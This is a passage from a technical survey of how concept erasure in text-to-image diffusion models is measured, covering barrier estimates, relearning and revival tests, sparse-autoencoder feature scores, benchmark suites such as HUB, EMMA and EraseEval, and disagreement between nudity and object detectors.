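The first step is to define an event *E*, for example that a detector's score for "church" in the finished image passes a threshold. The ideal barrier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the erased model reaches this event by itself:

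$$B(E) = -\ln P(E)$$

An event with a 1% probability has a barrier of 4.6, and a one-in-a-million event has a barrier of 13.8.

The second step is to add a control, a vector *u* that shifts the noise estimate at each denoising step. The weights stay the same. The cost of the control is

$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \lVert u_t\rVert^2\,\Delta t$$

where Δ*t* is the length of a step.

Let *P* be the erased model's normal distribution of paths from noise to image, and *Q* the distribution with the control. When sampling is random, the control's average cost equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is the average of ln(*Q*/*P*) over the controlled paths. Among controls that always reach the event *E*, the one with the lowest average cost reproduces the model's own successful paths in their natural proportions. Each of those paths becomes more likely by a factor of 1/*P*(*E*),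 so the lowest possible average cost is exactly −ln *P*(*E*), which is the barrier.

In practice, an optimiser searches for a small control over 20 steps from a few starting noises. The search could exploit a weakness in the detector and produce an image that only the detector recognises as a church. Zhu therefore counts the event only if the scores from two detectors, CLIP and DINOv2 (an image network trained without captions), both pass their thresholds. The search optimises against both, so it could still fool them together, but that should be harder.

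The barrier's size depends on the erasure method. Across 31 erased models, a CLIP-only version of the barrier averaged 258 for ESD, 146 for UCE and 4 for SLD. SLD's low average makes sense because it leaves the weights unchanged.

Most of the control's push comes in the early steps, when the latent is still mostly noise. When RECE had erased the concept "church", switching off the control in the first half of sampling removed 97% of the control cost. This may help explain why RECE resists prompts but fails the completion test, in which the base model runs the early steps.

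### How well the barrier predicts reappearance

Zhu compared the barrier with how often the concept reappeared in 1,500 ordinary images per model, as judged by detectors not used to calculate the barrier. Across 18 combinations of concept and method, covering nudity and five objects, the rank correlation was −0.76 (95% interval −0.92 to −0.69), so concepts with higher barriers tended to reappear less. In all 18 pairs of methods that could be compared on the same concept, the method with the higher barrier had the lower reappearance rate.

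Eleven of those pairs include SLD, which is easy to rank because it barely erases anything. The other seven are harder to rank, and the barrier ordered all of them correctly, which would happen by chance about once in 96 attempts. This is good evidence for the ranking, but it comes from only five concepts.

The barrier's absolute size can't be read as a probability. RECE's barrier for nudity was 224.5, which would imply odds of about one in 10⁹⁷, but nudity appeared in 1.4% of its images, equivalent to a barrier of 4.3. Zhu explains that the optimiser finds a workable push but not the smallest one. Running the optimiser for 2.5 times as long reduced some barriers by about 40%. Zhu claims only that the ranks are reliable.

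Comparing barriers between concepts is also unreliable. UCE's barrier for gas pumps (286) was slightly higher than RECE's for churches (279), yet gas pumps appeared in 26% of UCE's images, while churches appeared in only 7% of RECE's.

A much simpler measure did almost as well. The distance between the erased and original cross-attention weights ordered 18 of 19 pairs correctly when Zhu predicted each concept from the others, compared with 18 of 18 for the barrier. The simpler measure needs the original weights and is always zero for SLD. But its success raises the possibility that the barrier mostly reflects how much a method changed the model. (Weight changes can reveal more than their size. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, used them to identify which concepts a developer had erased.)

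The barrier also saves little time. Zhu reports that calculating one takes one to five minutes on a graphics processor, while generating and checking 1,500 images takes a few minutes. For a concept that still appears in 1% of images, counting takes about as long and gives an actual rate. The barrier would be more valuable for events too rare to count, but Zhu has shown only on a two-dimensional toy problem that a related method can estimate such probabilities.

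However, the paths can help with repair. Zhu used the easiest paths, along with ordinary images in which the concept had reappeared, to choose further edits. These edits reduced nudity from 16.2% of UCE's images to none of 1,500. The same number of random edits reduced it to 1.4%. For churches erased with RECE, the chosen edits cut the rate from 7.1% to 2.1%, while random ones raised it to 8.8%. The chosen edits therefore targeted something specific to the remaining concept, although the ordinary images may have provided some of the information used to choose them.

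Nearly all these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhu repeated the test for churches and parachutes on a compressed version of Stable Diffusion and found the same pattern, but that model uses the same text encoder and image decoder as the original. Flow-matching generators would need a new definition of the barrier, because the probability argument relies on random sampling steps, which they lack.

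An earlier test, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), also uses inversion to find a starting noise that produces a picture of the erased concept, then measures how likely that noise would be in normal use. The noise was still plausible after erasure. This is more informative than showing that some noise can produce the picture, though part of the picture may still come from the noise rather than the model.

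### How much training brings a concept back

Another approach is to train the erased model on the concept again and count how many images or training steps it needs. If the knowledge is still there, relearning should be quick. But "quick" needs a comparison, because generators also learn new concepts quickly. The best comparison is a model that never learned the concept:

$$\text{saving} = 1-\frac{N_{\text{erased}}}{N_{\text{never learned}}}$$

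Each *N* is the number of images or steps a model needs to reach the same recognition rate. For example, if an erased model needs 50 images and a model trained without the concept needs 200, the saving is 75%. A saving near zero would suggest that the erasure left little useful knowledge behind.

A model can also relearn a concept slowly because the erasure damaged the model. Teaching both models an unrelated new concept would test for this. If the erased model learns that concept more slowly too, its slow relearning isn't evidence that the original concept was removed.

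Li and colleagues measured relearning for Van Gogh's style using LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They trained each model for 100 steps, with one image per step, on Van Gogh imitations generated by the base model. Afterwards, the erasure rate was between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune. The rate for AdvUnlearn fell from 92% to 72.5%, and the rate for Li and colleagues' own method fell from 99% to zero.

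*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports similar results for objects, which returned in high quality after light fine-tuning of models from which ESD or UCE had erased them. It concludes that these methods often suppress concepts only superficially. That may be right, but people also use LoRA to teach generators new styles. Without the same experiment on an unfamiliar style, the results can't show whether fine-tuning restored a concept the model still held or taught it again. Li and colleagues treat rapid recovery as potentially useful, because a developer may later want to reverse an erasure.

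### Concepts that return from unrelated images

Researchers can separate remembering from learning by leaving the test answers out of the training data. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) did this with language models, training them after erasure on paragraphs about the erased topic that didn't contain the answers. Any answers that came back must have survived the erasure or followed from what was left.

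The equivalent for image generators is to fine-tune on pictures that don't show the target. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the models on pictures of other celebrities. They did the same with automobiles, ships and birds, using pictures of other objects. The table shows how often a face detector or CLIP recognised the erased targets before and after this training.

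| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |

The celebrity results are strong evidence that most of these methods had left the faces in the model. Pictures of other people can't teach a model what 100 missing celebrities look like, and a detector that can identify 2,300 faces would rarely output the right name by chance. The object results are slightly weaker evidence, because CLIP could label a similar object, such as a truck, as an automobile.

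UCE's stability doesn't mean it removed the concepts. Its models did worst in the completion test and were the easiest to defeat with an optimised word vector. UCE probably cuts the link between a name and a face but leaves the face in the weights. Training on pictures of other people doesn't push the model to restore that link, whereas training on captioned pictures of the target does. This would explain why Van Gogh's style returned so quickly when Li and colleagues trained UCE's model on it.

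Very little training can bring back an erased concept. In one test, celebrities erased with MACE began to return after 20 training steps. After further training, a model from which MACE had erased automobiles even drew one in response to a prompt for an airplane.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, also found that concepts returned after training on general or unrelated prompts. They ordered the training images by similarity to the target and recorded when it first returned, the "revival point". Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used ten stages of this kind, with up to 500 images. They counted a revival when a classifier recognised the target in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score was no more than 0.02 below the base model's.

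After erasure with the wider version of ESD, golf balls returned at stage C1, described as 50 images, and Van Gogh's style returned at C6. With Receler, neither returned. Golf balls had no meaningful revival point with UCE, because the classifier still recognised them in 80% of images before the extra training began.

A revival point reflects both the number of images and their similarity to the target, because the stages start with the closest concepts. If the concept returns early, a few images may be enough, or images of similar objects may be especially effective. Running the stages in a different order would help distinguish these explanations.

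The 30% threshold also obscures how much of a style remains. Aladawi and colleagues developed an extra training step to make erasure last longer. It reduced the highest recognition rate for Van Gogh after ESD from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under the threshold, and they describe this result as complete protection. This is a real improvement, but the style was still recognisable in more than a quarter of the images at the stage with the highest rate. Publishing the recognition rate at every stage avoids this problem.

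### Harmless updates to a safe model

An erased concept can also return when nobody is trying to bring it back. A company might fine-tune an erased model on a customer's product photographs and release it without testing for nudity again. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) shows examples of models that began to produce harmful or explicit images after such updates, including models erased with STEREO and RECE. For most methods that were strong before fine-tuning, LoRA reduced safety less than training all the weights did. The paper reports the same kinds of failure in newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

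They measure the change in a model's harmfulness score, Δ*h*, and convert it into a robustness score:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}}$$

A model that doesn't change scores 0.5, not 1. The score also depends on the units: a rise in harmfulness of five percentage points gives a robustness of 0.007 if harmfulness is a percentage, as in the paper's formula for safety, but 0.49 if it is a fraction. The plain harmfulness rates before and after training are easier to interpret.

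### Why unrelated training can undo an erasure

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified linear model. Training changes a model's weights in certain directions, and erasure also works by changing them in certain directions. If the two overlap, training on other images can disturb the erasure. They derive a minimum size for the part of the training signal that falls in the erased directions:

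$$\text{size} \ge 2\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)\,\gamma}$$

Here *α* is the share of the original image's signal left at a given noise level, and *γ* is the smallest overlap between any training direction and the erased ones.

The formula is too weak to support their conclusion that any overlap makes some return of the concept inevitable. If even one training direction has no overlap, *γ* is zero and so is the guaranteed minimum. The formula also gives only the size of the change, and a change need not bring the concept back.

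Experiments on small networks fill part of this gap. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) considers two explanations for why unrelated training might restore erased knowledge. Almost any change to the weights might disturb the erasure, or the training might restore features that the erased concept shares with other concepts. The weights changed almost entirely along the line between the erased and original networks, which favours the second explanation. In an image generator, this could mean that relearning details of faces in general recovers part of an erased person's face. It is less certain that the explanation holds for large generators.

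### Measuring activations with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also examine what happens inside the model as it generates an image. *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a study of machine unlearning in general, found that many methods seemed successful mainly because a model's last-layer features no longer matched its classifier. The change in output therefore revealed little about the features themselves.

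Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, compare internal features before and after erasure. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a small number of active features, each ideally linked to one visual idea. For prompts about the target, they find the 20 most active features in the base model and the 20 most active in the erased model. They then calculate the share that appears in both lists, *r*, and do the same for other prompts:

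$$\text{feature overlap score} = \frac{(1-r_{\text{target}})+r_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

A perfect score of 1 means all the leading features changed for the target and none changed for other prompts. A second score uses the same formula but compares the strength of all features instead of listing the top 20. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, Xiahou and colleagues' own erasure method averaged 0.90 on the first score, compared with 0.76 for ESD, 0.58 for ConceptPrune and 0.57 for UCE.

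An unmodified model scores exactly 0.5 because all its features stay the same, but a ruined model whose features all change also scores 0.5. UCE's 0.57 could therefore come from too little erasure or too much damage, and we would need to see the two shares separately to tell which.

The comparison also favours Xiahou and colleagues' method, which trains the model to suppress features found by a sparse autoencoder. They acknowledge that the scores may favour such methods. A high score doesn't guarantee good images. ESD scored 0.93 for parachutes, but its four-step images looked abstract and cartoonish.

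Even a fair comparison would measure only which features are active when the prompt names the target. If a model draws a field instead of a church after erasure, its church features should be inactive whether or not it could still draw a church from another input. Measuring the same features during a completion test, or after training on unrelated images, would show whether they can become active again.

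## Benchmark suites

A benchmark suite is a ready-made test for erasure methods. It fixes the concepts to erase, the prompts, the detectors, the base model and the scoring rules, so researchers can compare a new method with older ones.

### Why separate tests could not be compared

Researchers used to make all these choices themselves when they introduced a new method. According to Wei and colleagues, MACE's developers erased 10 objects, 100 celebrities and 100 styles, while the developers of a method called SPM erased six objects and two styles. Moon and colleagues counted the prompts in such papers, leaving out unsafe content, and found that ESD and UCE were tested with one prompt per concept, MACE with five and Receler with 50. If one paper reports an erasure rate of 95% and another reports 90%, any of these choices could explain the gap.

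The table shows how many erasure targets each main suite has in each domain. For Six-CD, it shows only the domains covered.

| Suite | Objects | Styles | People | Unsafe content | Characters and logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnCanvas | 20 | 60 | – | – | – |
| Six-CD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| HUB | – | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| EraseBench | 28 | 15 | – | 12 | – |
| SEE | 79 | – | – | – | – |
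| EvalIGMU | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | – | – | – | 3 | – |
| EraseEval | 6 | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| EMMA | 79 | 40 | 50 | 7 | 30 |

Papers that introduce a suite usually list what earlier ones lack, and these lists contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues swap the numbers of styles and objects in UnlearnCanvas. HUB, the benchmark by Moon and colleagues, has no objects, includes unsafe content and measures retention in several ways, but Chen and colleagues describe it as a test of objects and styles that doesn't check unrelated concepts.

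### Different kinds of retention

UnlearnCanvas (2024) introduced three accuracies. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images in which a classifier no longer recognises the target. In-domain retain accuracy is how often the classifier recognises other concepts of the same kind, such as the 59 styles that remain after one is erased. Cross-domain retain accuracy is how often it recognises concepts of the other kind, here the 20 objects.

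A single retention figure would hide large differences between the two domains. In Li and colleagues' tests, for example, erasing Van Gogh with ESD damaged other artists' styles far more than it damaged unrelated objects. UnlearnCanvas is still in use. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) used its 1,200 combinations of style and object to test a method that edits only the text encoder.

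Six-CD (2024) covers more domains and also distinguishes prompts that include the target from those that don't. Its in-prompt CLIP score measures how well the model draws the rest of a prompt that names the target. Fuchi and Takagi cite its finding that the harmless prompt "model, an oil painting" produces a nude about 13% of the time. Liu and colleagues object that Six-CD leaves out image quality and robustness and relies on existing detectors.

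SEE, by Saha and colleagues, has 64 prompts for each object in its tree, one for every combination of size, colour and material, any of which can be left out. UCE failed to erase particular kinds of vehicle, which was typical. For seven of the 11 broad categories, when prompts named members of the erased category, CLIP still recognised the category in more than 80% of images from every method.

EraseBench, the suite from *Erasing More Than Intended?*, groups concepts by their relation to the target concept. It excludes concepts that image generators consistently struggled to draw, which avoids some of the problems with weak base models. Eleven people also compared images of concepts that should have survived erasure. They judged the base model's images to be better and less distorted than those made after erasure with UCE.

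### Longer prompts and other languages

HUB has by far the most prompts per concept, about 16,000. Roughly 10,000 are English prompts meant to produce the target. To write them, a language model first lists attributes of the target, such as war and bloodshed for violence, and then combines up to three of them in each prompt. Another 5,000 are translations of 1,000 of these prompts into five languages, and the last 1,000 come from Ring-A-Bell, the automated prompt search. Moon and colleagues left out objects because they thought few people would want to erase something as general as a car.

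Translated prompts revealed failures that English prompts had missed. When Concept Ablation was used to erase celebrities, the detector still found them in 2.2% of images from English prompts and 12.8% of those from translated prompts.

HUB also measures how well the model can still draw the 100 dictionary words closest to the target in CLIP's vector space. When the target was Pikachu, one of these words was "banana", probably because both are yellow. The base model drew a banana in 80% of images, compared with 20% after erasure with ESD and 10% with Receler, though each figure comes from only ten images. Such losses would be easy to miss with a hand-picked list of cartoon characters.

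None of the seven methods did best on every measure. Receler erased the target most often, leaving it in 8.6% of images, compared with 64.9% for the base model. But it was the worst at drawing the other things in a prompt that named the target. UCE did best on four measures of quality and retention but left the target in 25.0% of images.

### Unsafe content

Chen and colleagues compared 13 methods. Methods that steer sampling did best on ordinary unsafe prompts. SLD at maximum strength had a relative erasure of 91.8%, compared with 70.6% for AdvUnlearn, the best of the fine-tuned models. The two versions of ESD had only 5.4% and 7.9%, although Zhu measured about 90% for ESD on the sexual prompts in I2P.

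The task probably explains much of this gap. Chen and colleagues gave every method that needs only text the same 14 keywords, from "nudity" to "disturbing", so ESD had to erase nudity, violence and horror together. They suggest that ESD's settings need adjusting for each concept. A shared test can therefore underrate a method by using it in a way its developers did not plan for.

They also introduced a measure of precision for nudity, the genital ratio difference. It is the relative erasure of breasts, genitals and buttocks minus that of other body parts, such as feet and armpits. SLD at medium strength scored highest, at 12 percentage points, while SalUn scored −6, meaning that it removed harmless parts more thoroughly than sensitive ones. The score should be read alongside the two erasure rates, because a method that removes 12% of sensitive parts and no others scores the same as one that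 removes 92% of sensitive parts and 80% of others.

EvalIGMU, by Liu and colleagues, has only four targets: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. Its main strengths are its roughly 2.9 million images and the classifier they retrained after auditing detectors. They scored ten methods on forgetting, preservation, image quality, robustness and efficiency, and found that most did poorly on at least some of these, especially preservation and robustness.

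One of their preservation measures compares CLIP scores:

$$\text{CSDR} = \text{average of } \frac{|s_{\text{base}}-s_{\text{erased}}|}{s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here *s* is an image's similarity to the prompt without the target, such as "a man walking through wheat fields". The base model receives that prompt, and the erased model receives the version that asks for Van Gogh's style. A lower score on this measure should mean better preservation. But ordinary variation between images keeps the score above zero even for a perfect erasure, as it does with their LPIPS measure.

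### More concepts and the cost of erasure

EMMA, by Wei and colleagues, has 206 targets, the most of any suite with a known total, but tests only five methods. Its 13 metrics cover indirect prompts, similar concepts and bias, all discussed earlier, and three of them measure efficiency.

Wei and colleagues report that erased models take two to ten times as long as the base model to generate an image, but these times are hard to interpret. UCE only changes the numbers in existing weight matrices, so its model should do the same amount of calculation as the base model. Yet its measured time ranged from 5.1 to 19.8 seconds per image depending on the domain, compared with about 2.5 for the base model. Differences in software or in how the computer was being used are more likely to have caused the slowdown than the erasure.

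The time needed to erase a concept also varies between suites. UCE took about six seconds in HUB's tests but between 30 seconds and 11 minutes in EMMA's. Some methods differ so much in speed that this variation doesn't affect the comparison between them. Selective Amnesia, the slowest method in HUB, took about 20 days of computing on one graphics processor.

### Combining removal and retention

Suites often combine several results into one score, and the type of average can decide which method wins. For a removal score *a* and a retention score *b*, the three common averages are

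$$\text{arithmetic}=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad \text{geometric}=\sqrt{ab},\qquad \text{harmonic}=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Suppose method A scores 95% on removal and 20% on retention, while method B scores 60% and 50%.

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 57.5% | 43.6% | 33.0% |
| Method B | 55.0% | 54.8% | 54.5% |

The arithmetic mean puts A ahead, although A has lost most of its other abilities. It would also give 47.5% to a model with 95% removal and no retention, whereas the other two means would give zero. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance the most.

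EraseBench uses the harmonic mean of three scores: removal of the target, removal of its synonyms and retention of its neighbours. Receler ranked first when the neighbours were objects that looked like the target (77.6) but last when they were similar artists (41.0), because it retained few of those artists' styles. An arithmetic mean would have given it 56.3 for artists. The unmodified model, which erases nothing, scored 29.3 for artists.

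EraseEval, by Fuchi and Takagi, has three criteria: how well the model follows the rest of a prompt that names the target, whether prompts that only imply the target bring it back, and whether other abilities survive. Four numbers between 0 and 1 measure these:

- *M*₁ compares captions of the base and erased models' images for prompts that name the target. It becomes zero for an image if both the captioning model and a separate detector find the target.
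- *M*₂ applies a similar check to prompts that imply the target, but compares the images directly.
- *M*₃ is the erased model's CLIP score on COCO captions divided by the base model's, with a maximum of 1.
- *M*₄ falls as the image-quality distance CMMD rises above the base model's value, and reaches zero when the distance has doubled.

The final score is their geometric mean:

$$M=\sqrt[4]{M_1M_2M_3M_4}$$

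A zero on any measure therefore makes the whole score zero. SDD, a fine-tuning method, scored zero in all four domains because its *M*₄ was zero. This seems justified, since its CLIP score had fallen by at least 60%. However, a method that did much less damage would also score zero if it doubled a small CMMD.

SDD's results also reveal a weakness in *M*₁. Despite this damage, SDD scored about 0.94 in every domain, close to the scores of models that still worked well. Caption similarity probably stays high for almost any pair of pictures, which would mean that *M*₁ mostly measures whether the target was detected.

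The geometric mean can also make weak removal look better than it is. For objects, ESD scored 0.485 on *M*₁ and 0.302 on *M*₂, which have a geometric mean of 0.38. Including *M*₃ and *M*₄, both about 0.99, raises the final score to 0.62. Nearly every method scored close to 1 on these two measures, so they raise most scores but do little to distinguish the methods.

HUB averages ranks instead of scores, which gives each measure equal weight. UCE had the best average rank (2.8), ahead of Receler (3.3), although it came sixth of seven at removing the target. Of the nine measures, five concern quality or retention, only three concern removal, and one is computing time. Leaving out computing time and weighting the other two groups equally puts Receler first (2.8) and UCE second (3.4). Neither weighting is right for every purpose, and the removal results are more useful to a developer who mainly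 wants to block a concept.

### What the suites leave out

Most of these suites use generators from 2022. EraseBench, EraseEval and the benchmark by Chen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion 1.4. EMMA also uses it for four of its five methods, and SEE uses it for its main results. HUB uses version 1.5. Using these generators makes results easier to compare with older papers, but provides little evidence about generators with different text encoders and denoisers.

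The suites also reuse existing detectors. HUB and EMMA both use Q16 for unsafe content and the GIPHY detector for celebrities, and EMMA adds NudeNet and the 129-class style classifier. If a method scores well on two suites that share a detector, the detector's errors may explain both results.

Many suites test only a few concepts per domain, even though some concepts are much harder to erase than others. Fuchi and Takagi found little difference between methods on three objects that earlier papers had often used (tench, gas pumps and golf balls), but large differences on cats, dogs and frogs. If erasure rates vary between concepts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over four concepts has a standard error of 10 points, compared with about 3 points for 40 concepts. HUB uses thousands of prompts per concept, but this doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing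 only three kinds of unsafe content.

Once a suite's prompts are public, developers can choose settings, anchors or lists of protected concepts that do well on them, even without training on the prompts. EraseEval reduces this risk by having a language model write new prompts for most concepts, but two papers may then test the same target with different prompts. It would be better for an independent group to keep some prompts and concepts secret and run the tests itself.

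Most of the evidence discussed so far for newer generators such as FLUX comes from papers that introduce a method and choose their own tests. *TEA* and *GEM*, for example, used different cut-offs for the same detector. Lee and colleagues report that their edited text encoder also works in FLUX without further training, but they compared methods on UnlearnCanvas. EraseEval needs only prompts and images, so in principle anyone could run it on FLUX.

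To move a suite to a new generator, testers have to replace the base model and check the prompts and detectors again on the new model's images.

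## Do the metrics agree on which method is best?

Two metrics can give different rates for how often the target concept appears, or different rankings of the methods. In Zhu's tests with explicit prompts, NudeNet flagged 9.8% of ESD's images and 16.4% of UCE's. On the same images, a second detector, which classifies the whole image, flagged 3.5% and 20.2%. ESD did better on both detectors, but UCE failed 1.7 times as often as ESD by the first and almost six times as often by the second. That difference doesn't affect the choice between the two methods, but it matters to someone deciding whether either model is safe enough to release.

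### Four measures, four orders

The table ranks the four methods that Wei and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using their results for everyday objects. A rank of 1 is best.

| Method | Direct prompts | Long descriptions | Similar objects kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| UCE | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ESD | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Concept Ablation | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

No two columns rank the methods in the same order, mostly because the columns measure different things, not because of measurement error. Concept Ablation is best at preserving similar objects because it erases hardly anything. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps. UCE beats ESD on FID by 34.64 to 34.81, a difference that another set of seeds could easily reverse, while third-placed MACE is nine points behind.

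For all five kinds of target in the benchmark (objects, celebrities, styles, unsafe content and logos), Concept Ablation was the worst of the four methods at removing a named target, and ESD was the worst at keeping similar concepts. The best method for removal varied, with MACE leading for objects and unsafe content, UCE for celebrities and logos, and ESD for styles. ESD also had the best or second-best FID for every kind of target, so choosing by FID would have favoured the method that did the most damage to similar concepts.

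### CLIP against a classifier

Disagreement is more worrying when both metrics measure removal on the same prompts. Lu and colleagues scored images generated from direct prompts with CLIP similarity and a classifier. UCE had a lower CLIP score for the target than gradient ascent (22.4 versus 24.3), which suggests that UCE removed more. But the classifier recognised the target in 4.4% of UCE's images and only 0.6% of gradient ascent's.

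The classifier's ranking has better support. The paper reports CLIP score standard deviations of 5.2 for UCE and 2.7 for gradient ascent. If these describe the spread across the 13 targets, the 1.9-point gap between the two methods' averages has a standard error of about 1.6. For the classifier, the standard deviations are 1.1 and 0.5 percentage points and the gap is 3.8. The two metrics' averages also cover different targets, since CLIP's includes three artistic styles in addition to the classifier's ten objects.

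Chance may not be the whole explanation. If gradient ascent and Task Vector are excluded, both metrics rank the remaining five methods in the same order. The two excluded methods are the ones that often replaced the target with one consistent alternative, which Lu and colleagues describe as a nearby concept. If a model draws another old building instead of a church, the image may stay fairly close to "church" in CLIP's vector space even though the classifier no longer recognises one. The replacement would then get a worse CLIP score than an unrelated picture, even though many users would prefer it.

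The two metrics agreed much more closely on the paper's other tests. The table gives the rank correlation between them across all seven methods, calculated from the published averages. A value of 1 means both metrics rank the methods in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings have no relation.

| Test | Range of classifier results | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 0.0% to 4.4% | 0.25 |
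| Prompt search | 3.7% to 26.8% | 0.82 |
| Optimised word vector | 0.6% to 71.2% | 0.96 |
| Unrelated concepts | 52.2% to 75.0% | 0.89 |

On direct prompts, all seven methods leave so little of the target concept that a small bias in either metric can determine their ranking. With an optimised word vector, only Task Vector and STEREO swapped places between the two metrics, and their classifier scores differed by 0.1 percentage points.

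### Three nudity detectors

The best evidence for agreement comes from Zhu, who compared three different kinds of nudity detector: NudeNet, the whole-image detector, and CLIP, which Zhu used to compare the images with written descriptions. All three detected the least nudity in images from RECE, followed by ESD, UCE and the base model.

The metrics agreed poorly about individual images. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two metrics agree after correcting for chance, was at most 0.21 for any pair, where 1 is perfect agreement.

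Two detectors can rank the methods identically and still have a low kappa if one is much stricter than the other. Suppose one flags 10% of images, and the other flags 60%, including all those flagged by the first. They give the same label to 50% of the images, compared with 42% expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.14. Both could still rank the methods correctly, since a model that produces more nudity will usually trigger both more often. Zhu's detectors did differ greatly in strictness, with the CLIP detector flagging between 29% and 99% of images depending on the model.

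However, this was an easy test. It included only three erased models, and three detectors that ordered them at random would all agree once in 36 attempts. The models were also far apart, and their confidence intervals under NudeNet don't overlap. (The paper gives NudeNet's range in the comparison with CLIP as 0.8% to 18%, although NudeNet flagged 88.2% of the base model's images in the main results. The comparison may therefore have used other images or settings.)

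Methods with similar scores sometimes changed order depending on the detector. On the 931 sexual prompts from I2P, NudeNet flagged fewer of RECE's images than ESD's (1.4% versus 1.9%), while the whole-image detector flagged more (4.3% versus 3.9%). Each gap is only four or five images. In the 20-seed test by Komaei Koma and colleagues, ESD scored slightly better than ACE on NudeNet and slightly worse on Open-NSFW2.

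Detectors can also agree by chance when two models score nearly the same. On explicit prompts, the whole-image detector flagged 43.1% of SLD's images and 44.3% of the base model's. NudeNet gives the same order, but the whole-image detector's 1.2-point difference is well within sampling error.

Zhu found similar agreement for objects. Two image classifiers with different architectures had a rank correlation of 0.96 across 15 combinations of object and method. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so most of the combinations were easy to order.

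### Rescoring the same images

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* provides a harder test by comparing 12 methods and variants on four sets of adversarial nudity prompts. The main results use the safety rate from a vision-language judge, which does not count images without a person as successes. An appendix rescores the same images with NudeNet at a confidence cut-off of 0.8.

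The table shows each method's rank by the judge, then by NudeNet. SAFREE steers sampling, SGF is an add-on to it, and EBSG is the paper's own method.

| Method | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | P4DN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBSG | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 (tied) | 1 → 3 | 1 → 2 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 2 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 4 → 1 | 5 (tied) → 1 |
| SDD | 3 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 2 → 6 |
| RECE | 4 (tied) → 2 | 8 → 2 (tied) | 3 → 4 | 5 (tied) → 3 |
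| SLD, weak | 12 → 12 | 12 → 12 | 12 → 12 | 12 → 12 |

Across the 12 methods, the rank correlation between the two evaluators is between 0.74 and 0.86 on the four sets. Their rankings are similar for the weak methods, but their top-ranked methods differ on all four sets.

Part of the disagreement arises because the scores measure different things. RECE drops from second to eighth on Ring-A-Bell when the judge grades it, because nearly half of its images show no person. That doesn't explain the results for SAFREE with SGF on P4DN. The judge labelled 25.8% of those images as full nudity, while NudeNet flagged only 6.0%, so their labels differ on at least 30 of the 151 images. NudeNet may have missed real nudity because of its high cut-off. The judge may also have overreported nudity, since people rejected most of its "full violation" labels in the paper's human study. Labelling the disputed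 images by hand would take a few minutes and show which evaluator was wrong.

Each winner may also have an advantage under the evaluator that ranks it first. The judge's rubric suits EBSG's aim of keeping a person in the picture. The paper describes the SGF setup as "NudeNet-routed", so NudeNet, which ranks it first, seems to be involved in generating its images. This doesn't guarantee a good score. The paper also describes another add-on, Safe Denoiser, as NudeNet-routed, and adding it to SAFREE increased the share of images that NudeNet flagged on all four sets.

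EBSG's lead under the judge is too large to be random variation. Over three runs on P4DN, EBSG averaged 96.5% with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 72.6% and 3.1 points for SAFREE with SGF. But plain SAFREE averaged 72.5% on the same set, so the judge's scores don't distinguish it from the version with SGF, which did clearly better under NudeNet.

The paper also rescored six other themes from I2P with Q16, using 60 images per theme for each method. The judge ranked EBSG first of seven methods on all six themes. Q16 also ranked it first for shocking content, harassment and hate, but fifth for violence and self-harm and sixth for illegal activity. For violence, EBSG was only six images behind the top method under Q16, which could be chance.

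For self-harm, the judge and Q16 ranked the methods in almost opposite orders. SLD at maximum strength came last by the judge, with a safety rate of 5.0%, but first by Q16, which flagged only 13.3% of its images. The most likely reason is that SLD often removed the whole subject, so Q16 detected nothing harmful and the judge labelled the images not relevant. If so, SLD's ranking depends mainly on whether a harmless but unrelated picture is an acceptable response to a prompt about self-harm.

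### When detector errors cancel

If a detector has the same recall and false-positive rate for every method, and its recall is the higher of the two, the measured rate always rises with the true rate. Even a very inaccurate detector then ranks the methods correctly, given enough images. A correction that uses the same error rates for every method, like Zhu's, keeps the measured order, so it can't show whether that order is right.

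The order can change when recall differs between methods. With *r* for recall and *t* for the true rate, and ignoring false alarms, method A appears better than method B, although it truly fails more often, when

$$\frac{r_A}{r_B} < \frac{t_B}{t_A}$$

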